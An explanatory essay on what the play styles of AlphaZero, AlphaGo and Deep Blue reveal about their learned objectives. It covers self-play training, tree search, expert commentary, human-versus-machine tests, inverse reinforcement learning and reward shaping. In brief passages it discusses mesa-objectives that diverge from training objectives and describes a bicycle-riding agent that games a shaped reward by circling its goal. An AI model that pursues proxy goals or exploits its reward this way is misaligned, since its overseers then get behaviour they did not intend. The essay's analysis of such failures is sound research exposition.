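# What the style of superhuman game agents reveals about their learned objectives

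## How game agents choose moves, and what could count as their objective

A game agent is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. The best of them have long played above human level. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Much of the research on what such agents learn concerns a successor of AlphaGo called AlphaZero, and programs that copy its design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero as a single learning method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It started from random play, with no knowledge beyond the rules, and within 24 hours it had beaten a leading program in each game.

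Strong players describe a program's games much as they would a colleague's, calling the program aggressive or patient, greedy for space or indifferent to losing pieces. A style, in this sense, is a recurring pattern in an agent's choice among reasonable moves, apart from how strong it is. Whether we can infer an aim from a style, for example that a program that keeps attacking the king aims to attack it, depends on what in the program could count as an aim, and so on how the program chooses its moves.

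### A few terms from chess and Go

In chess, the player who traps the opponent's king wins, and many games end in a draw. Material is the total value of a side's remaining pieces, conventionally counted as one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. A player who makes a sacrifice gives up material on purpose for something harder to count, such as an attack. King safety is how well the surrounding pieces and pawns shield a king, and mobility is how freely a side's pieces can move.

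In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is the area a player has securely enclosed. Influence is the weaker control that a group of stones has over the open space around it.

Players often talk about material, mobility and territory because these help them win. In chess, though, none of them counts towards the result, so a player who is nine points ahead in material still loses if checkmated.

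### Handwritten and learned evaluation

Before AlphaZero, programmers wrote these quantities directly into their programs. Stockfish, the chess engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, described each position by handcrafted features, including material, mobility, king safety and pawn structure. It multiplied each feature by a weight, which its developers had tuned partly by hand, and added up the results. A fast search looked ahead through continuations, assuming best play by both sides and skipping lines that could not affect the choice. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that all strong chess and shogi programs before AlphaZero relied on this kind of search and game-specific rules of thumb.

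For an engine of that kind, "it values material" has a literal meaning, because anyone can open the source code and read how much a knight is worth.

AlphaZero has no such list. A neural network takes in the position and produces two outputs. The policy, written p, assigns a probability to every possible move. The value estimate, written v, is a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that predicts how the game will end. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined a chess version in which the position passes through twenty layers of 16,384 numbers each before the network splits into the two outputs. Nobody labelled any of these numbers "king safety", but researchers can look for such a concept with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict it from the network's activations.

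### Training by self-play

AlphaZero produces its own training data. The current network plays both sides of a game, using a search (described below) to choose each move. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the result z, and the probabilities π that the search gave to the moves. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

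l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted and actual result. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the policy matches the probabilities the search produced. The third penalises large parameters, which keeps the network from fitting noise. The improved network plays the next games, its search produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for about nine hours, covering 700,000 updates and 44 million games.

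The game result z is the only thing in this procedure that resembles a goal. The formula has no terms for pieces, attacks or space. Because z comes from games between copies of the same agent, v learns to predict the result when AlphaZero plays both sides, which may differ from the result of perfect play.

### How search settles the move

AlphaZero chooses moves by running Monte Carlo tree search, although it could use the policy alone and play the most probable move each time. The search consists of many short simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the result updates the running averages of all the moves leading to it. If the line reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the result and the network's estimate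 is not used.

At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move a, from the choosing player's perspective. P(a) is the probability the policy gave move a before any search. N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of those that continued with move a, and k is a constant. The second part of the score starts out large for moves with a high P(a) and shrinks as n(a) grows. After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

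An invented example shows how this can overturn the policy's first choice. Suppose a player has two options, a safe capture to which the policy gives 0.8 and a sacrifice to which it gives 0.2. Every position examined after the capture evaluates to 0.1, and every position examined after the sacrifice evaluates to 0.5. Let k be 1. An unvisited move starts with an average of 0, as in AlphaZero according to the *Alphazero Primer* from Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design). N starts at 1 because the network's evaluation of the current position counts as a visit.

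| Simulation | Earlier visits (capture / sacrifice) | Score of capture | Score of sacrifice | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | capture |
| 5 | 4 / 0 | 0.46 | 0.45 | capture |
| 6 | 5 / 0 | 0.43 | 0.49 | sacrifice |
| 7 | 5 / 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | sacrifice |
| 13 | 5 / 7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | sacrifice |
| 14 | 5 / 8 | 0.60 | 0.58 | capture |

For five simulations the search follows the policy. On the sixth it tries the sacrifice, finds a better value, and from then on chooses it most of the time. By the eleventh simulation the sacrifice has more visits than the capture, and after 800 it has about 745 of them. If this had been a training game, the next update would also have pushed the policy towards the sacrifice, so the network would give it a higher probability in similar positions.

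The outcome depends on the search trying the sacrifice at least once. If the policy had given it a probability of 0.001, the search would have run nearly 12,000 simulations before trying it, and the program would have made the capture without discovering that the sacrifice had a higher value. To guard against this, AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the policy's probabilities at the current position during training.

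In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), researchers at DeepMind and Columbia University worked out what this procedure amounts to. The shares of visits that the moves receive approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the policy's original probabilities P. The search, in other words, goes for high estimated value and pays a price for leaving the policy behind. The weight λ of that price falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. In the example above it is 0.24 after 13 simulations and 0.035 after 800. The constant k sets the price too. As *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out, a very large k reproduces the policy as it was before search, and a k near zero simply picks the move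 with the highest estimated value. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) offers another way to see the compromise: it is essentially the distribution at which all moves have equal scores. The 0.58 and 0.59 at simulation 13 are already close to that.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing its most probable move every time, reached 3,055. That gap is huge, since a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. But the network alone was still close to the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion, which was rated 3,144. A good deal of what an observer sees on the board is therefore already in the network's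 policy before any search.

### Four things that talk of aims runs together

When someone remarks that a program "wants" to attack, the remark could refer to any of four things.

The training objective is the quantity that training rewards, which for AlphaZero is the expected result. Engineers specified it, so it is known exactly, but it does not settle every choice between positions. A certain draw and a wild position with even chances of winning and losing are both worth 0. If an agent steers towards the wild position, and observers call it aggressive, that preference comes from something other than the reward. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) observes that all winning final positions are equivalent under a win-or-lose reward, whatever the margin, so an AlphaZero-type agent may make moves that lose it points. A human opponent might interpret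 such moves as generosity or caution.

The value estimate is the network's prediction of that result, and it can be wrong. It can also disagree with the policy, since the loss function has no term that ties the two outputs together. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check the network against every legal position. The agent learned to play optimally, but its value estimates were badly wrong in many positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never met in training. In some cases the policy picked a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss with high confidence. These errors didn't show in play because the agent used search. Chess and Go have too many positions for the same check, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The result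 is still a reason not to treat v as the agent's real opinion and its moves as following from that opinion.

A learned prior is a general tendency in a network's move choice, acquired because it usually worked in training. If recapturing a piece was right in most training games, the policy will put a high probability on recapturing, even in the occasional position where recapturing loses. Like a habit, this tendency needs no representation of what the move is for.

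An intermediate aim is something worth having because it tends to lead to a win, such as extra material or a safe king. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation gave such aims their own weights. In AlphaZero, an aim like winning material might show up in the value estimate, if positions with extra pieces get higher predictions, or in the policy, if captures get high probabilities. It might also show up only in the particular line that the search found, or only in a commentator's description of the move. In ordinary positions these possibilities all lead to the same move, because winning a piece usually helps to win the game. They can lead to different moves in unusual positions, the most familiar of which involve sacrifices.

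The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a related distinction between the base objective, which training uses to select among possible systems, and a mesa-objective, which a trained system uses to select among its own outputs if it is itself an optimiser. The two can differ because training only finds an objective that performed well in the training environment. A trained system need not be an optimiser, in which case it has no mesa-objective.

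AlphaZero fits this scheme awkwardly. It certainly optimises, but its engineers hand-wrote the search that does the optimising, while the quantity the search maximises comes mostly from the network. Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Some hold that the whole agent pursues the training objective, because with enough simulations the search would reach the ends of games and score them by the rules, and the network only reduces the computation needed. Others hold that an agent guided by learned estimates pursues whatever those estimates track, which may be only a correlate of winning. A reader commenting on the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* took a middle position, describing AlphaGo-style agents as direct reward maximisers initialised and guided by learned heuristics.

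The middle position describes the machinery best, though the balance between real results and network estimates shifts during a game. A few moves from checkmate, many simulations reach a final position, so the search can use the real result. In the opening, 800 simulations come nowhere near the end of the game, and practically every number the search uses is a network estimate. The agent's learned objective, meaning what its own computations favour, is then the estimated result minus a penalty for departing from its usual moves. Style shows mostly in positions like these, where the search can't reach the end of the game.

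### Three accounts of a perceived style

AlphaZero's sacrifices support more than one explanation. In *AlphaZero*, published on DeepMind's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote that the program seems to value material less than human players do, which sounds like a general preference. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a journal article the same team published that week, interprets the sacrifices as a sign that AlphaZero's evaluation depends more on context than the rules of earlier engines did. On this reading, AlphaZero may value pieces as much as humans do in general and just be better at spotting positions in which a piece is worth giving up.

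The second reading is an example of what can be called the objective account, which holds that a style results from pursuing the training objective accurately. The program sacrifices because the sacrifice improves its expected result, and any agent of the same strength would tend to do the same. The preference account holds that the agent has acquired a leaning that the objective does not require, through its learned priors or a bias in its value estimates. The projection account holds that observers attribute to the agent a trait or aim that its computations do not contain. They may be generalising from a few memorable games, or explaining strong moves in the terms they would use for a human player.

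The accounts predict different results when somebody changes the objective, the network's internal state or the observer. One way to change the internal state is steering, which pushes the activations in a direction associated with a concept.

| Account | Change the training objective | Change the internal state | Change the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The style moves in the direction that the new reward pays for. Separate agents trained on the same reward end up with similar styles. | Suppressing the concept behind the style makes the agent weaker. | Experts who do not know which program played still recognise the style, and so does a simple count of moves. |
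| Preference | The style may outlast the change. Separate agents trained on the same reward may differ. | Steering turns the style up or down at little cost in strength. | As for the objective account. |
| Projection | The descriptions do not follow the change once the agents are equally strong. | The moves change, but no single internal pattern corresponds to the description. | The descriptions change or disappear once experts no longer know the player's name, reputation or results. |

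Varying the amount of search is another way to test whether a bias comes from the policy or the value estimate. The weight on the policy's probabilities falls as simulations accumulate, so a bias found only in the policy should fade with more search. A bias in the value estimate can persist because the search keeps using the same biased estimates.

These accounts can all be true of a single trait. AlphaZero may sacrifice pieces more often than other engines, which anyone can check by counting, and it may do so mostly because the sacrifices are good, with a few extra made out of habit. If so, an observer who calls it fearless is describing a real pattern but also adding a motive. Observers can seldom identify the motive from moves alone, because quite different internal goals can produce the same play.

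## The style experts report, and how reliable such reports are

The most detailed expert description of AlphaZero's chess is *Game Changer* (2019), by two English players, grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan. DeepMind gave them unpublished games and evaluations, and ran test positions for them. They sorted what they saw into recurring patterns, several of which are specific enough for anyone to check in the game records.

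### Patterns in AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero often pushes a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, until it stands close to the enemy king, and leaves it there. Another pattern is the long-term sacrifice, in which AlphaZero gives up material with no quick way of winning it back, in return for time, space or lasting damage to the opponent's position. Sadler and Regan also describe AlphaZero restricting the enemy king by taking squares away from it long before any checkmate is in view.

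AlphaZero combined the last two in a game against Stockfish that the book calls "Endgame class". It let a white knight go off to capture a far-advanced pawn that Sadler counted among AlphaZero's strongest assets. AlphaZero then pushed its pawns on the other side of the board and trapped the white king near the corner, where it stayed until Stockfish lost. In another game, AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, and Stockfish's queen ended up in the corner with a single legal move.

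Sadler already knew AlphaZero's play but did not foresee its plan in "Endgame class", where he expected it to exchange a bishop for a knight and invade in the centre. In a different game, after AlphaZero had sacrificed two pawns near the enemy king, he expected it to line up its pieces on one of the files this had opened, but it opened the centre instead. Two missed predictions don't refute a general tendency, but they show how much easier it is to fit a description to a move after seeing it than to predict the move.

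Human players show these patterns too. Sadler and Regan print a 2007 game in which Magnus Carlsen, then 16, advances his rook's pawn in the same way, and a game from 2000 in which Judit Polgar ties down an enemy king. A claim about AlphaZero's style therefore has to be that it does these things more often than other players of its strength would in similar positions.

Sadler and Regan suggest that AlphaZero's search could lead it to play attacking chess. Stockfish judges a position by the best line it has found, while AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has examined. They think this draws AlphaZero towards positions that are promising in general, much as a human player may choose a position because it feels good and work out the details later. Matthew Lai, an engineer on the AlphaZero team, told them that because the program maximises its expected score, "it is not so tied to keeping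 the material balance". Both explanations are conjectures based on the program's design, and both could be true even if AlphaZero has no taste for attack.

Experts in other games have also described strong programs as risk-takers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including one from Noam Brown, who helped build the poker program Libratus. Brown recalled that it sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was $100 in the pot. An expert at the board game Diplomacy recalled a program that abandoned its entire homeland and came back to win a very strong position. Dharna and colleagues argue that such programs maximise their average result, while people tend to guard against the worst case. If so, experts who call a program "reckless" are describing how far it departs from human caution, and the program may have no liking for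 risk.

Some observers describe AlphaZero by likening it to a player they know. The announcement by Silver and colleagues quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who was pleased that it played in a dynamic style "much like my own". Sadler compared studying its games to finding the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as his hero Alexander Alekhine, and credited AlphaZero with a "very human sense of consistent purpose". The play may well be dynamic, but Sadler inferred the sense of purpose from it.

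The choice of games also distorts these reports. In its main match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. DeepMind published 210 of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish and a selection of 20 that Sadler had picked as the best. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AlphaZero sacrificed material in 100 games and won 60 of those, and that it won 95 of the other 900. Someone who read only the wins would find a sacrifice in almost four out of ten games, compared with one out of ten across the whole match.

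Some of what looks like AlphaZero's style in these games may also come from Stockfish's weaknesses, since a spectacular attack needs an opponent who allows it. Lai told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero draws more than 90% of its games against itself at tournament speed.

### Move 37 and hindsight

The most famous move by a game program is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which by conventional standards gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

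Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because, as DeepMind explains, it had first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games. The estimate came from the network that imitated humans, so it does not measure how good AlphaGo judged the move to be. The same network proposed moves to AlphaGo's search, which chose move 37 despite its very low starting probability. This suggests that AlphaGo played the move for its estimated winning chances and not out of habit. Google gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so a low figure is not a sign of machine thinking.

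Professionals' first reactions to move 37 were unflattering. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, recalled in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players thought the operator might have put the stone in the wrong place. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the day of the game, a poster repeated a rumour that the champion Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous autumn, first found the move odd, then beautiful. In DeepMind's London office, Marc Lanctot and his colleagues spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be".

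Experts viewed the move more favorably after AlphaGo won. Lee said it had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Six months later, Gu Li, Fan Hui and Zhou Ruiyang wrote a detailed commentary on the match for DeepMind, with access to AlphaGo's assessments from during the games, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016). On a Google Arts & Culture page, Fan Hui calls the move a moment of inspiration from a player free of human tradition and teaching. The claim that AlphaGo was free of human teaching can't be quite right, since this version began by studying human games.

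People have since conflated several claims about the move. One is that it was a good move, and later analysis supports this. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, would have played one preliminary exchange and then the same move. KataGo might share a bias with AlphaGo because it also learned by self-play, but the move's fame could not have influenced its choice.

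It is much less clear whether the move won the game. David Silver said in 2020 that it did, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay by a computer scientist who rates chess players from their moves, cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee said after the game that he had never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Neither KataGo's agreement nor the result can confirm the interpretation that the move was creative or part of a plan.

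Hindsight is the tendency to find an outcome more predictable, and the steps towards it more purposeful, once we know how things turned out. A comment on the fifth game shows how easily it can affect judgements of a move. After AlphaGo's win, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that one of its early moves "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". Had AlphaGo lost, few people would have looked for creativity in the move. The later readings of move 37 may still be right, since the professionals also had months to study it. But they already knew the result when they studied it, so nobody can tell whether the study or the result changed their minds.

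### Deep Blue and beliefs about the player

Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue shows how an expert's firm ideas about his opponent can affect what he reads into its moves. Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million positions per second. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* recounts that Kasparov beat it in 1996 with three wins, two draws and a loss, then lost the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5.

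Near the end of the first game of the rematch, Deep Blue was losing and made a rook move that seemed pointless. Kasparov won, but the move bothered him enough that he and his team analysed the natural alternative. They found that it lost by force some twenty moves later, and concluded that Deep Blue had calculated that far ahead. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet bishop move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov thought this play was too human for a computer. He resigned in a position that analysts soon concluded he could have drawn, and he hinted that a strong player had intervened. IBM denied it and later published the program's logs.

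Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, gave a simpler explanation of the rook move in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He said a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it picked one at random. Retellings sometimes confuse this move with the ones that made Kasparov suspect human help, which came in the second game. The account relies on Campbell's memory fifteen years later, but he was well placed to know and had little reason to invent an embarrassing error.

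The rook move may have unsettled Kasparov and so made him lose the match, but this is conjecture. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that he played about 200 rating points below his usual form, which is consistent with his being unsettled but could have other causes.

If Campbell is right, Kasparov, the world's best player, saw extraordinary depth in a move with no reasoning behind it. A day later, he attributed moves that a computer had chosen to human intervention. He was judging each move partly by what he believed computers could do, and he revised that belief in opposite directions within two games.

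### How far players agree about styles

Not all strong players accept that style exists. The former world champion Anatoly Karpov said he had none and simply looked for the best move, to which Kasparov replied that having no style was Karpov's style. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people whether style exists. Most came from university teams at a tournament in Bologna in September 2025, and the rest were arbiters, club players and other experts. Of the 50, 92% said that it does, in the sense of a recurring pattern of preferences in choosing moves.

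The wording made that answer easy to give, because the only alternative was that nothing matters except the search for the objectively best move. On another question, 80% agreed that moves alone identify a professional player, but they had just read in its introduction that commentators and machine learning studies suggest players have "fingerprints". The researchers also had a stake in the answer, since they were building a chess program from networks that each imitate one grandmaster.

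Respondents agreed less when they had to apply the idea to particular players. Between 71% and 88% accepted each of four categories: attacking, positional, solid and creative. But when asked to assign one to each of ten leading grandmasters, they agreed strongly on only four: Viswanathan Anand, Fabiano Caruana, Hikaru Nakamura and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. On average, 19% said they could not assign a style, and some described Carlsen as "universal". The respondents knew the players' names and reputations, so even the four agreements may partly reflect what they had read.

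When asked what makes a player recognisable, 88% of respondents chose a leaning towards aggression or defence, and 60% chose a preference for certain openings. Only 36% chose decisions between equally good moves, where style is easiest to separate from skill. Most respondents (70%) thought style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess completely.

Frisoni and colleagues asked about human players, so the survey is only indirect evidence about engines. It suggests that experts share a vocabulary for style but apply it inconsistently, which makes it hard to treat "AlphaZero is an attacking player" as a measurement. The differences between players may still be real, because a statistical model can sometimes identify players from their moves even where people can't agree on a label.

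### Telling human play from machine play

Judging whether a person or a machine made the moves is simpler than naming a style. Alan Turing proposed a chess version of this task in 1948, two years before his better-known conversational test, and specified that the human should be "a rather poor" player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) argues that the concentration and strict rules of chess may make people play like machines. If so, an observer's failure to tell them apart would not show that the machine plays like a human.

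Strength makes it hard to test whether players can recognise a superhuman program by its style, because they can identify it from its lack of errors. *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) tested players' judgements of their opponents in games they played themselves. According to SR Research's *CASE STUDY* of the experiment, 24 players each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents, one of whom was a human rated about 1100. *Can you tell a human opponent from a machine?*, an article about the study, reports that every game began from a balanced position without forcing tactics, so that the first moves depended on judgement.

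One of the computer opponents was a weakened version of Stockfish, and participants relatively often labelled its moves "strange". Eisma and colleagues concluded that the test mainly measures whether a program can make humanlike mistakes. Players who notice odd mistakes are noticing a real feature of the program, but that feature comes from weakening it, so their reports are weak evidence of how they would judge its best play.

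*Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (Yuda, Kamei and colleagues, 2021) allows a direct comparison between human observers and a statistical measure in a fighting game. Fourteen people watched four short clips and were asked which of the eight characters humans were controlling. They were right 37% of the time, wrong 41% and unsure 22%. With 41 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, they did about as well as they would have by guessing. One clip showed two identical computer players, and observers judged them differently.

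The researchers then tested three experienced players, who scored eight, six and two out of ten. The eight may be luck, because if all three had tossed coins, at least one would have scored eight or more about 15% of the time.

The statistical measure did better than the observers. Yuda and colleagues described each player by how often every sequence of three consecutive actions occurred, and compared these profiles on a scale from 0 to 1. Profiles of the same person against different opponents had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.44 to 0.65 for different people. So the players had consistent habits, but observers could not use them to tell humans from computers in clips of one to three minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to the observers, since each profile drew on ten matches.

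The same study also shows that a labelled difference in style may not appear in measured play. The game's built-in computer player has a setting called "aggressiveness", which rises from 0.1 at the easiest level to 0.6 at the hardest. Yet the profiles at different levels had an average similarity of 0.88, as high as the similarity between one person's profiles against different opponents. Either the measure misses the setting's effect, or the setting, despite its name, has little effect on the overall pattern of play.

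In *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go*, Coquidé, Georgeot and Giraud (2017) separated humans from programs using only small patterns of stones. They took 8,000 games by human amateurs and 8,000 by each of two programs, GNU Go and Fuego. For every move, they recorded the surrounding stones in a three-by-three square of points and linked this pattern to the next move played nearby. They ranked the 1,107 possible patterns by how central each was in the resulting network. To compare two rankings, they used a distance that is 0 for identical rankings and about 450 for unrelated ones.

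The rankings from two halves of the human games were 44 apart, and those from two halves of the GNU Go games were 24 apart. The human and GNU Go rankings were 193 apart. AlphaGo's ranking was also distinct from the human one, although only 50 AlphaGo games were available.

These distances show that the programs' moves differ measurably from those of amateurs. But AlphaGo is far stronger than any amateur, and strength alone could change which patterns occur, so the distances don't show that the difference is between machines and humans. A ranking of small patterns also can't support or refute particular descriptions of style, such as the "bias for complications" that the professional Michael Redmond saw in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo Game 6* (2017).

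### What a sound test of expert perception requires

To test whether experts perceive a program's style, researchers would have to remove the cues that misled observers in these episodes. The experts should not know who played, who won, or how long each move took, since thinking time can reveal a computer. A computer's involvement can be hidden even in face-to-face play. Gizmodo's *The "chess Turing test"* describes an early experiment in which a team relayed a computer's moves by radio to a player facing the German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger.

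The choice of comparison players matters as much as the blinding. If experts compare AlphaZero with weaker players, they may be recognising its strength rather than its style, so the other games should come from programs with about the same rating. Those programs should start from the same positions as AlphaZero and face the same range of opponents. The games shown to the experts should be a random sample that includes draws.

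The experts should also work separately and agree beforehand on what each description means on the board. For example, "restricts the king" could mean that the enemy king has fewer safe squares after 30 moves than in the other programs' games. Counting such features can then show whether a description that several experts agree on is true. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik's blind assessment of AlphaZero meets part of this standard.

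The most demanding test would ask experts to predict one program's moves. They would study a sample of its games, then see new positions, each with two moves of nearly equal value, and pick the one the program played. Knowing which move is better would hardly help them, so success would depend on knowing the program's preferences. A single expert guessing at random would get at least 60 of 100 positions right only about 3% of the time.

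## What behaviour alone can show about an objective

An expert who passed such a test would show that some description of the program's style predicts its moves, but not whether the program has the aims the description mentions. Philosophers debated this question, using chess programs as their example, decades before AlphaZero.

### A program that brings its queen out early

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early." This is a beginner's mistake, because the opponent can bring out pieces while attacking the queen. The designer said one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained no rule about the queen, and the habit emerged from its calculations about other things.

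The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that Dennett told the story in a review of a book by Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that a belief can play a part in reasoning only if the mind explicitly represents its content. Dennett saw no reason to expect talk of beliefs to match the mind's machinery more directly than the designer's remark matched the program. The standard reply is that a computer must explicitly represent the data it works on, such as the positions of the pieces, but need not represent every rule it follows.

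Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) had already explained why such descriptions work. It describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace the electrical signals through the machine (the physical stance), follow the program's instructions (the design stance), or assume that the computer has certain goals and information and work out the most rational move (the intentional stance). Dennett thought the best chess computers had become too complex for anyone to predict by the first two methods, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

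Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His definition doesn't require that the system really has them, and he did not think successful prediction was enough to establish what was inside the system.

This method is harder to apply to superhuman programs, because a person who can't find the best move can't predict it by assuming that the program will play it. Dennett mentioned this limit himself. A description such as "it restricts the enemy king" avoids the problem, because an observer can use it to predict something about the move without having to find the move.

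The main objection is that very different mechanisms can make the same description predictive. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) invented several that would bring a queen out early. One program considers moves by its least valuable pieces first, and turns to the queen only if none of those moves scores well enough. Its scoring rewards aggression, which suits the later game, but pawns and knights can seldom be aggressive in the opening, so the program turns to the queen too soon. Another program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, Cummins wrote, getting the queen out is "the opponent's goal!" A program could also contain an explicit instruction to move the queen early. Cummins argued that it would still merely execute the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when pulled, and could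 not reason from it or revise it in the light of evidence.

An opponent could chase the queen equally well in all these cases, but the programs would play differently from one another if conditions changed. For example, the program with the poor plan for the centre would keep its queen at home against opponents too weak to exploit its tactics.

Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, tried to defend the ascription by tying desire to function. On this view, a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing that outcome about, so a fungus that traps roundworms wants to eat them. Chandler counts bringing the queen out early as a tacit desire. But in Cummins's story it is a side effect of scoring rules that serve another purpose, so Chandler's test seems to exclude it.

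### Many rewards fit the same play

Inverse reinforcement learning is the mathematical problem of recovering a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given strategy (a rule that picks an action in every state) is optimal.

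Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition that such a reward must meet. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, and the strategy picks action a* in state s. The strategy is optimal if, for every state s and every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

P is the probability that an action leads to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the strategy's expected total reward from there. Many rewards satisfy the condition, because it only requires the chosen action to do at least as well as the others. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every strategy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

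That solution is easy to dismiss, but others look like real aims. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of adding rewards during training to guide a learner. They showed that one kind of addition never changes which strategy is best. Give every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the learner on each move

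F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Over a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted payments add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between cancels. In chess we can set γ to 1 and the potential of a finished game to 0, which leaves −Φ(s₀). No move can affect this amount. The same sum from any later position s gives

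Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the expected total reward after move a with best play to follow, and Q′ is the same total with the extra payments. Every move in the position loses the same amount, so the best move stays the best.

Suppose the potential is 0.05 for each point of material by which a player leads. Winning a knight then adds 0.15 to the player's reward, and the end of the game subtracts it again. A player who sacrifices a knight loses 0.15 and regains it at the end. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) works out the parallel with potentials in physics. Height on a hillside is a familiar example, since a walker's net climb depends only on where the walk starts and ends, whatever the route.

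Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based can change the best strategy in some environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which a program steering a bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal indefinitely. A potential-based reward would have penalised it whenever it moved away.

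Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the 1999 guarantee concerns a single agent, whereas chess has two players. The argument still applies because an opponent with a fixed strategy is part of the player's environment. The added rewards therefore don't change a player's best reply to any opponent.

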